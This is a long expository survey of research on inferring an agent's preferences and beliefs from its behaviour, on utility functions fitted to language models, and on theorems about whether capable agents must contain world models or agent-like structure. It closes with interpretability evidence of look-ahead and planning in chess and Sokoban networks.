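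Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help to identify the right pair of planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that generates the policy contains enough information to compute it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, needs only that description and perhaps one more line. A rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else, is nearly as short. These unhelpful pairs are therefore about as simple as possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the intended pair also takes very little code, so the reversed pair is of similar length.

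The claim that the intended pair is more complex than the unhelpful ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible account of a person has to settle many details that the policy leaves open. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state exactly how much of each offer is due to this bias. The conjecture is plausible, but the mirror-image problem remains even if it is false. The results also depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the intended pair had the shortest possible name, though doing so would require already knowing the pair.

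### Does everything maximise something?

Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can always define one that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A stone on a beach, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying still. It is therefore trivial to say that a system maximises a utility function.

Representation theorems avoid this objection only if there is a limit on how finely an observer may divide the outcomes. Without a limit, no choices break the axioms. Suppose a shopper would swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry and a cherry for an apple. No utility function over the three fruits fits these choices. But if the observer counts "an apple she kept" and "an apple she got for a cherry" as different outcomes, the cycle disappears, and her choices can be explained by a liking for swapping.

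We could also require the utility function to be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it explains. The stone fails this test, because "lie still" is no shorter than an account of what the stone does. A chess program passes, because a table of its moves would be enormous and "win the game" is one line. This is a good reason to describe the chess program in terms of goals, and some formal tests of agency develop the idea. However, the test doesn't identify which goal the program has. The program's search is also a short description of the table, so "make the move that this search would choose" is almost as compact a goal as winning.

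### Watching in more environments

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. Its methods usually assume that the agent behaves optimally, or nearly so. Even then, observing the agent in a single environment often isn't enough to identify its reward function. A rat that always runs to the left arm of a maze, where it is warm and there is cheese, might be after the warmth or the cheese. An experimenter can find out which by moving the cheese to the right arm.

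*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity in inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The first, called experimental, comes from having too few observations. The second arises because different reward functions can represent the same aims. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The paper proves that observing the agent in the right environments can eliminate experimental ambiguity, and that in one setting a small number of environments is enough. The second kind is unavoidable but largely superficial.

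The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Without that assumption, a rat that follows the cheese to the right arm of the maze may like cheese and choose well, or hate cheese and choose as badly as possible. An anti-rational planner with the reward reversed behaves the same as a rational planner with the original reward in every maze an experimenter could build, so testing the rat in more mazes can't distinguish the two explanations.

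### Assumptions about mistakes

An observer who can't assume that an agent is perfectly rational has to assume something about how it errs. A common assumption is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the action's value and β is a positive number. Better actions are then more likely, which rules out the anti-rational planner. The observer can also use the frequency of each action to infer differences in value. If the agent chooses A three times as often as B, the value of A is higher by (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β.

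Assuming noisy rationality works well for random slips but badly for habits. The man with the alarm clock sleeps late every day, so an observer who made this assumption would become more confident each day that he wanted to. Armstrong and Mindermann describe other methods that include particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the biases and preferences together. An observer using such a method could conclude that the man wants to get up at six, because a bias towards immediate comfort would explain why he sets the alarm in the evening and ignores it in the morning.

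The conclusion is only as reliable as the list of biases, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about biases "normative assumptions" because they determine what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that a small set would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. This seems a reasonable aim, but the preferences would then come partly from the data and partly from whoever wrote the assumptions.

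### Preferences and beliefs as descriptions

We could instead treat probabilities and utilities as only a summary of an agent's choices, as some economists treat preferences. Then there would be no fact about which explanation of the trader's bets is right.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that an agent's choices can't prove that its beliefs obey the laws of probability, because beliefs that break those laws can fit the choices equally well. He replaced each probability p with a strength of belief b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. An agent that ranks acts by the sum of (b − 1) × U, where U is the utility of each outcome, makes the same choices as one that maximises expected utility, because b − 1 equals 9p. But b doesn't obey the laws of probability. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, each has a strength of 5.5, which adds up to 11, although certainty has a strength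 of only 10.

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems can't provide the foundations of decision theory. In their view, the theorems neither characterise an agent's degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rule that it should maximise expected utility. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) notes that nothing in the theorems requires the probabilities constructed from preferences to match the agent's degrees of belief.

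Treating the parts as descriptions avoids this problem, but then they can't explain what the agent does. For example, if "she thinks rain is likely" only summarises the trader's bets, it can't also be the reason she made them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* takes a middle position, on which representations that determine the same preferences may or may not be psychologically equivalent. Whether the difference between two such explanations matters depends on the purpose. A bookmaker who wants to predict the trader's next bet can use either one. A friend who wants to help the trader needs to know which is correct, because the trader needs a better forecast if she overestimates the chance of rain, and a loan if she is short of money on wet days.

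### Utility functions fitted to language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions about their preferences quickly and cheaply, so researchers have begun to fit utility functions to the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them choose the one they preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, and swapped the order of the outcomes in half of those trials because models often favour an option for its position.

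They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A larger gap or a smaller variance makes the choice more predictable.

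For GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices in pairs that the researchers had held back. When the same method was applied to random answers, it predicted 50.3%. The utilities fitted more capable models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The largest models also named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. These results largely withstand the objection that everything maximises something, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and the method failed on random answers.

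It is harder to say what the utilities measure because, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, each model may assume a different starting point. A model that believed cancer had already been cured might give little value to news of a cure, so a difference in beliefs would look like a difference in preferences.

The wording of the question may have affected the best-known finding of Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, for instance one in which some number of people from one country are saved from a terminal illness. The question did not state what happens to the people in the other option, so the model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of news. One online commenter reran the experiment with a question that stated who would live and who would die in each case.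 The rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, although the model still valued Japanese lives more. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities barely changed when they varied the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, but none of those variations made the consequences more explicit.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a user to six models and asked how much that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. If the user would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost the same, the price change should be $50. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and favoured opposite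 offers in 2% to 13%.

Even the best-fitting utility function was off by an average of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The models were judging on behalf of a user, so these results are not evidence about their own preferences. People's answers to such questions also depend on the wording, and the experiment had no human group for comparison. But the experiment shows that a utility function can fit answers in one format well and fail when the format changes.

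Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted preferences affect anything other than the answers. They first repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was the best. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models, which did not see the promise, then judged which piece of work was better.

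The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work done from the same prompt without the appeal. A utility function that predicts a model's choices between outcomes may therefore not predict how hard the model works for them. Alternatively, the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, in which case the result would reflect their beliefs and not their preferences. But work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause, so the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

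## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Beliefs fitted to an agent's choices summarize those choices, but they don't prove that anything in the agent predicts its environment. Several researchers have looked for such a proof in how well agents perform tasks. If a task can't be done well without a world model, then any system that does it well must have one, however it works inside.

### The good regulator theorem

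The best-known attempt to prove that a capable agent must contain a world model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that must keep some outcome steady while the rest of a system varies, such as an airport control tower coping with snow and changing traffic. Engineers at the time regarded building a model as one way to design a regulator. Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that it was necessary, and that a brain must therefore model its surroundings to keep the organism alive.

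They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Suppose that in one state the regulator picks at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by shifting some probability towards the commoner outcome. For example, if the two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, a shift to 70% and 30% lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A regulator that has already reached the lowest possible entropy therefore never picks in this way. All its responses to a given state lead to the same outcome, so it may as well use only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state.

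Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model, but it is only a deterministic policy and need not predict what the system will do next. The "every" in the title also goes beyond the theorem, because a regulator that picks at random among equally good responses does just as well without being a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

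The mapping can even give the same response to every state. Suppose a regulator has to keep the light in a room constant, and closing the shutters makes the room equally dark in any weather. A regulator that always closes them achieves zero entropy. Its policy maps both sun and cloud to "closed", so it counts as a model of the weather, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects the theorem as evidence that regulators model their environments.

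Conant and Ashby also compare regulators that react to errors with regulators that react to the causes of errors. A regulator that reacts to errors can't be perfect, because the error has to occur before it responds. For example, a cow's brain increases heat production if the cow's blood cools. But when icy air blows on the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the blood gets warmer without cooling first. Acting before the error occurs is a good reason to respond to causes, but a reflex connecting skin to muscle could do that without a model of the weather.

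### The internal model principle

Control theory has a related result called the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham formulated for linear systems in 1976. It applies to disturbances that follow a pattern, such as a steady hum that a pair of headphones has to cancel. Once the headphones cancel the hum perfectly, their microphone picks up nothing, so they have no error to react to. But they still have to produce the opposite sound wave, so something inside them must oscillate in time with the hum.

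Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, state the assumptions behind a general version of this argument. An environment produces the disturbances, and nothing else affects the environment. A controller observes and acts on the "plant", the thing it must control, which here is the sound at the ear. From any starting point, the whole system must eventually reach a set of target states and stay there. After that, the controller must run without using its input. Finally, each state of the environment must occur with exactly one state of the whole system. Under these assumptions, the controller works as a simplified copy of the environment. Each environment state has a matching controller state, and when the environment changes state, the controller moves to the state that matches the new one.

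The assumptions are strong. Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to justify the exact match between states of the environment and states of the whole system. Many practical controllers also never stop using their input. For example, a controller that has to hold a noisy process within a margin of error must keep reacting to the noise.

Their Bayesian reading treats the controller's states as beliefs. Several phases of the hum may match one state of the circuit in the headphones, and an observer can say that the circuit then "believes" the hum is in one of those phases. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. They change over time as they should for someone who knew how the hum behaves, but observations don't affect them, just as a correctly set clock keeps the right time without being corrected.

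### A theorem that covers doorstops

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, need far weaker assumptions. Their agent and environment each have a state, and both change in deterministic steps. An observer chooses which combinations of the two states are good, for example all those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it is inside. For each agent state x, the observer can then define

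ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The "belief" of a regulator in state x is the set of environment states that can occur together with x while the regulation is working. For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 19°C and 22°C, the thermostat in its "on" state "believes" that the room is in that range.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently. The agent never rules out a possibility that its old beliefs, its action and the sensor reading left open, though it may forget some of what it knew. Its beliefs also always imply that the goal is being met. So every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop, their example, has only one state, so its one "belief" never changes. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each clue, and attributing them to the detective is informative.

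The observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the set R, and also supplies the rule for how the environment changes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an ordinary thermostat has a world model, because the knowledge that heaters warm rooms comes from the observer. The theorem is also consistent with the many simulated creatures in artificial life research that do their tasks with no apparent model. An observer can attribute models to them, but some of those models may be nearly as empty as the doorstop's.

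### Agents with many goals

A doorstop regulates well because it has only one thing to do. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied a harder case in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues then considered agents facing new goals instead of new environments.

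The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P_ss'(a) that the next state is s'. The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of rewards, such as reaching a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, in which case its depth is n. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

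The theorem assumes the agent is competent at all goals up to depth n. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The agent's policy must be deterministic, but the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was designed or trained, or about whether its preferences obey the axioms of decision theory.

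Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and looking at its first action. Suppose the courier robot is familiar with a sticky gate that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to push the gate ten times, returning to it after each push. The robot succeeds if it first turns left and the gate then opens at most r times, or if it first turns right and the gate then opens more than r times.

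If r is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so the robot should turn right. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it should turn left. An observer who sees the robot switch between r = 6 and r = 7 can conclude that the gate opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range. The observer can reconstruct all the transition probabilities without watching the gate, by asking similar questions about every state, action and next state.

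A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 201, the right-hand side is √(0.5/200) = 0.05. Other values give:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
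| 0.5 | 0 | 801 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 201 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 801 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 201 | 0.003 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But the bound is weak for rare events. In the last row, the error can be three times the event's probability, so the agent doesn't have to know that the event can happen.

Agents whose goals concern only the next step don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for these goals can't be used to narrow down any single transition probability. To get the gate open at the next step, the robot only has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It would push whether the chances of success were 70% for pushing and 20% for pulling, or 7% and 2%.

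They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. This suggests that the method does not depend on the strict condition, at least in a small environment.

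Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose two traffic lights always change together because one controls the other. The transition probabilities are the same whichever light is in control, so the courier can pursue any goal without knowing which one is. But if a repair crew disconnects one of the lights, the courier has to know which light controlled the other to predict what the remaining light will do.

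### Randomness and hidden states

Many trained systems choose their actions partly at random, and most real agents see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem applies only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so an agent could have a failure rate of one half and know nothing about the gate.

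The result for hidden states is surprising because it covers an agent that receives the same observation everywhere and so never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the result depends on the goals referring to the true states and having no time limit. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the gate and push it often enough, and it may achieve its goal without realising. The robot only needs to know how often the gate opens, so that it can make its first choice, between "at most r" and "more than r". If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be perfect without knowing anything about the gate. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

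Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent does not act at random. The observer can ask the robot to choose between having the gate open several times in a row and having it fail once. If the gate opens on 70% of pushes, the chance of three openings in a row is 34%, the chance of a single failure is 30%, and the chance of four openings in a row is 24%. A perfect robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but prefers one failure to four openings. From these two choices alone, the observer can work out that the probability of the gate opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

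*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent is a generalist. If an agent is competent only at a limited set of tasks, its policy encodes a partial model that covers the actions relevant to those tasks.

### Low regret on average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a set of "selection theorems", which derive an agent's internal structure from its performance. For hidden states, the tasks are bets about observations, which avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's result. The observer names a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether that result will follow. If the result has probability p, m is the distance between p and one half, and w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, then

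regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose p is 0.9, so m is 0.4. An agent that makes the worse bet 10% of the time wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The best agent wins with probability 0.9, so the regret is 1 − 0.82/0.9 ≈ 0.089. An agent with low regret must therefore get most bets right, except where the result is close to a coin toss and the choice hardly matters. Its regret only has to be low on average across the tasks, which is a much more realistic assumption than competence at every goal.

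The agent therefore needs a memory. Suppose the courier robot reaches the same junction on two days. On the first day it has heard on the radio that the bridge ahead is open, and the chance of getting across is 0.9. On the second day it has heard that the bridge is closed, and the chance is 0.1. If the robot's memory is the same on both days, it bets the same way both times, and its average regret is 0.44 however it bets.

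These bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, because an agent bets the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. To find the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Decision theorists measure utilities in a similar way. If an agent with no regret chooses between betting on the result and each of ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

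The tasks must include enough bets where one side is clearly right and enough where the other side is. Otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer could do well, like the regulator that always closes the shutters. The structure that Nayebi derives also depends on the tasks. If the tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that each group requires. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but the agent need not store the distinctions in separate places.

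Even a perfect agent doesn't need to know everything about its environment. For example, a door might have two buttons, each of which opens it half the time. In one version, chance decides each time whether both buttons work or neither does. In another, exactly one button works each time, and chance decides which. Each button has the same probability of opening the door in both versions, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing whether the other button would have worked.

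### What it means to contain a model

The observer needs to know the agent's goal to recover the model. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model of the environment to find the goal, whereas Richens and colleagues use a policy and a goal to find the model. If the observer knows neither the goal nor the model, they again cannot separate the agent's beliefs from its preferences. For example, a robot that turns right at the start might expect the gate to open often, or it might want to fail and expect the gate to stay shut.

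The observer also needs to know that the agent is competent in the real environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is not competent there, an observer can construct a different model that makes its behaviour look competent. If an agent is competent only by the standard of its own beliefs, Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers those beliefs, which may be false.

Even when both conditions hold, the theorems prove only that the policy encodes a model, as Richens and colleagues state explicitly. They do not prove that the model is a separate part of the agent or that the agent plans with it. In a very small world, a lookup table with an entry for every goal and situation could meet their condition for competence. An observer could recover the transition probabilities by querying the table in the same way, though the table never calculates what will happen next. An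 agent "contains" a model in this sense if it carries enough information for someone to reconstruct the model. Zhu likewise points out that a system can combine prediction and action without having a separate model for each. Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it plans, and some trained networks show signs of planning.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal models in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that keep perceiving and acting without learning explicit representations. At the sticky gate, a robot built on this principle would push, look, and push again until it got through, without knowing how often the gate opens.

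The theorem about agents that care only about the next step supports Brooks, because many everyday tasks let an agent look again before each move. The either-or goals are different because the robot has to commit before it has tried the gate. If it could push the gate a few times first, it would not need to know the probability in advance, but would still have to learn it before choosing. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to learn some things during the task where nobody can model the environment well beforehand.

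Brooks may well be right that engineers don't need to build an explicit model into an agent, and these theorems don't contradict that. But if he means that an agent with no information about the effects of its actions could succeed at long, unfamiliar goals on the first attempt, the theorems refute that claim for the finite, unchanging environments they cover.

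## Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

The theorems on world models leave open whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be organised like one, with a world model, a goal and a search for actions that achieve it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, raised this question in a 2019 post. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* uses the term "pre-formal conjecture" for the claim that agent-like behaviour probably implies agent-like structure.

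Garrabrant thought his own question was badly specified, because he didn't know what "agent-like behaviour" or "agent-like architecture" should mean. He asked whether anyone could define the terms so that the claim was true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and he mostly thought not. The claim would be true if we defined agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, but it would then be trivial.

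A giant look-up table seems to be a counterexample, because it stores its actions instead of working them out. Garrabrant replied that an agent-like process may have been necessary to fill in the table. A program that prints every possible table wouldn't refute the claim either, because someone would still have to find the good one. In his longer version of the claim, there must therefore be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

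### The Sphex wasp

In an often repeated story, a digger wasp called the Sphex drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, however many times this happens. The routine looks purposeful, but the wasp does not seem to arrive at it by reasoning. One commenter asked Garrabrant whether the wasp might be part of a larger agent that did the searching over many generations, with the places where her ancestors lived as its "world model".

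The commenter thought the claim was almost certainly true on such a loose reading. Reliably getting a specific outcome requires information about that outcome, and any process that supplied the information would count as search. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution alone might not get much beyond behaviour like the wasp's unless it produced animals that could search for themselves.

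Including the causal history saves the claim but makes it less useful for prediction. Evolution isn't searching while the experimenter moves the cricket, so knowing that it once did is little help in predicting the wasp's response. The same is true of a neural network if only its training process did the searching. Later versions of the problem therefore concern structure inside the system.

### Selection theorems

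In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed a research programme on which kinds of agent a selection process favours. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition between firms. He wants to find an agent's "type signature", a programming term for the kinds of thing a function takes in and returns. For example, a goal might rank states of the world, whole histories, or things that exist only in the agent's world model.

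A selection theorem may answer only part of this question. According to one argument, an agent with an internal state, such as a memory, may have several utility functions, and it avoids any strategy that another strategy could beat on one of them without doing worse on the rest. As *Selection Theorems* points out, the argument doesn't involve selection. It shows only that each strategy such an agent avoids is worse than some alternative, so we would expect selection to favour the alternative, all else being equal.

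Solving the agent structure problem would require a much stronger theorem. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) hopes to show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. The search process is a subsystem that takes in a goal, from a fairly wide range of possible goals, and returns a plan. Apart from random noise, nothing else passes between it and the rest of the system. It need not try every action. The world model is another subsystem that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries.

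The theorems on world models don't meet this standard. Wentworth gives no credit for proving only that a system behaves as if it had a certain structure, and he names the good regulator theorem as an example. A proof must also allow for hidden states, but the original theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't. Nayebi's selection theorems do, but they concern what an agent's memory must distinguish, not whether the agent has separate parts for modelling and planning.

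Alex Flint, another researcher, replied to Wentworth with an example of an agent that mixes modelling and planning. Suppose the courier robot starts with a rough route. It generates some random maps of the city and scores each one by how well it fits what the robot has seen. It then adjusts the route slightly to suit each map, giving more weight to maps with better scores, before discarding the maps and repeating the process. Flint argued that the route would eventually converge on the one that an agent with an explicit model would choose, even though the robot never stores its overall picture of the city in memory.

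This method generally takes more computation, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two parts. Another example from the same discussion suggests why it might. A computer sends out simple robots every day and copies the ones that did best, so it is hard to say where its world model is. To speed this up, engineers could train a program to predict how well each design would do, and search for designs with good predictions. The computer would then have a clear world model and search process, both added only to save time. Separation is one way to gain efficiency here, but the example doesn't show that it is the only way.

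### Altair's formalism

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to turn the question into mathematics. His working definition of agent structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. The formalism goes through five steps:

1. Choose a class of environments. They must be varied, because in a class of mazes without loops, a policy of always following the left wall would succeed without being much of an agent.
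2. Choose a class of policies that includes look-up tables, utility maximisers and everything in between. The definition of each policy must cover its structure as well as its behaviour.
3. Run every policy in every environment for a time T. Keep those whose overall performance is within ε of the ideal.
4. Discard every policy whose description is longer than L bits. This removes the big look-up tables, which need more rows for every extra step, while a program that calculates its actions stays the same length.
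5. Give each remaining policy π a degree of agent structure S(π), which is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a look-up table.

The hoped-for theorem would provide a function f such that every remaining policy satisfies

S(π) ≥ f(T, ε, L)

and f would approach 1 as T grows and ε and L shrink. Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. L can't be smaller than the description of an actual agent, or no policy that performs well might be left.

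Altair said that he had left most of the objects undefined and given only their type signatures, so the statement was not yet a conjecture. Nobody could try to prove it without first defining S. Altair also accepted that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and said that a proof of this would be equally exciting. Dovetail explains that such systems could be useful without the dangers of agents.

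Researchers have since made progress on parts of the problem. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculated how short a program must be to rule out that it is a lookup table. Suppose a program has correctly answered N questions, and all the questions and answers are different. A table of them has 2N entries and takes up at least 2N log₂(2N) bits, even with the best compression. A program of 10,000 bits therefore can't be a table if it has correctly answered 502 questions, because 1,004 × log₂(1,004) is about 10,011.

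Harwood calls this a "very weak" selection theorem. The program could still combine a rule with a smaller table, and one commenter objected that almost all real programs do. Harwood accepted this but argued that ruling out a pure table matters because such a table fails on inputs it has no row for.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. If the environment has n states and m actions, and the observer starts with no knowledge of it, the policy reveals n log₂ m bits. With 20 states and 4 actions, that is 40 bits. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. It does not establish what form a world model must take.

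Neither result rules out that agent-like behaviour comes from a collection of heuristics, which can be much smaller than a table and still do well in many environments. The best response is to require the behaviour to be robust to changes in the environment. For example, a program that takes over computers through one security flaw has a large effect without planning anything, but it stops working when someone fixes the flaw. An agent with a world model and a search process could look for another flaw. But nobody has proved that a large enough set of heuristics couldn't cope with such changes too, so researchers have also looked inside trained networks to see what they contain.

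### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the engine's usual search program. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each move. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

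They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run. When they chose the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the square with the next largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

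The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Cutting it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple classifier identified the player's second move from the network's internal values 92% of the time.

These experiments followed a single line of play, so they showed look-ahead but not a search through alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

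A network can have such an algorithm and still not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers shifted the network's internal values away from favouring safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An observer who saw only the original moves might have concluded that the network hadn't looked ahead.

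### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in world model. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal values, which way the player would later enter each square and which way a box would later leave it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the whole board.

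To test whether the network used the plan, the researchers made levels with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box. They took a vector from their classifiers and added it to the network's internal values for squares on the short route, so that the network represented those squares as ones it would never use. They also added a vector pointing towards the long route. The table compares how often the network then solved the level by the long route with how often it did so when they added random vectors of similar size.

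| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From the classifiers | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the classifiers | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

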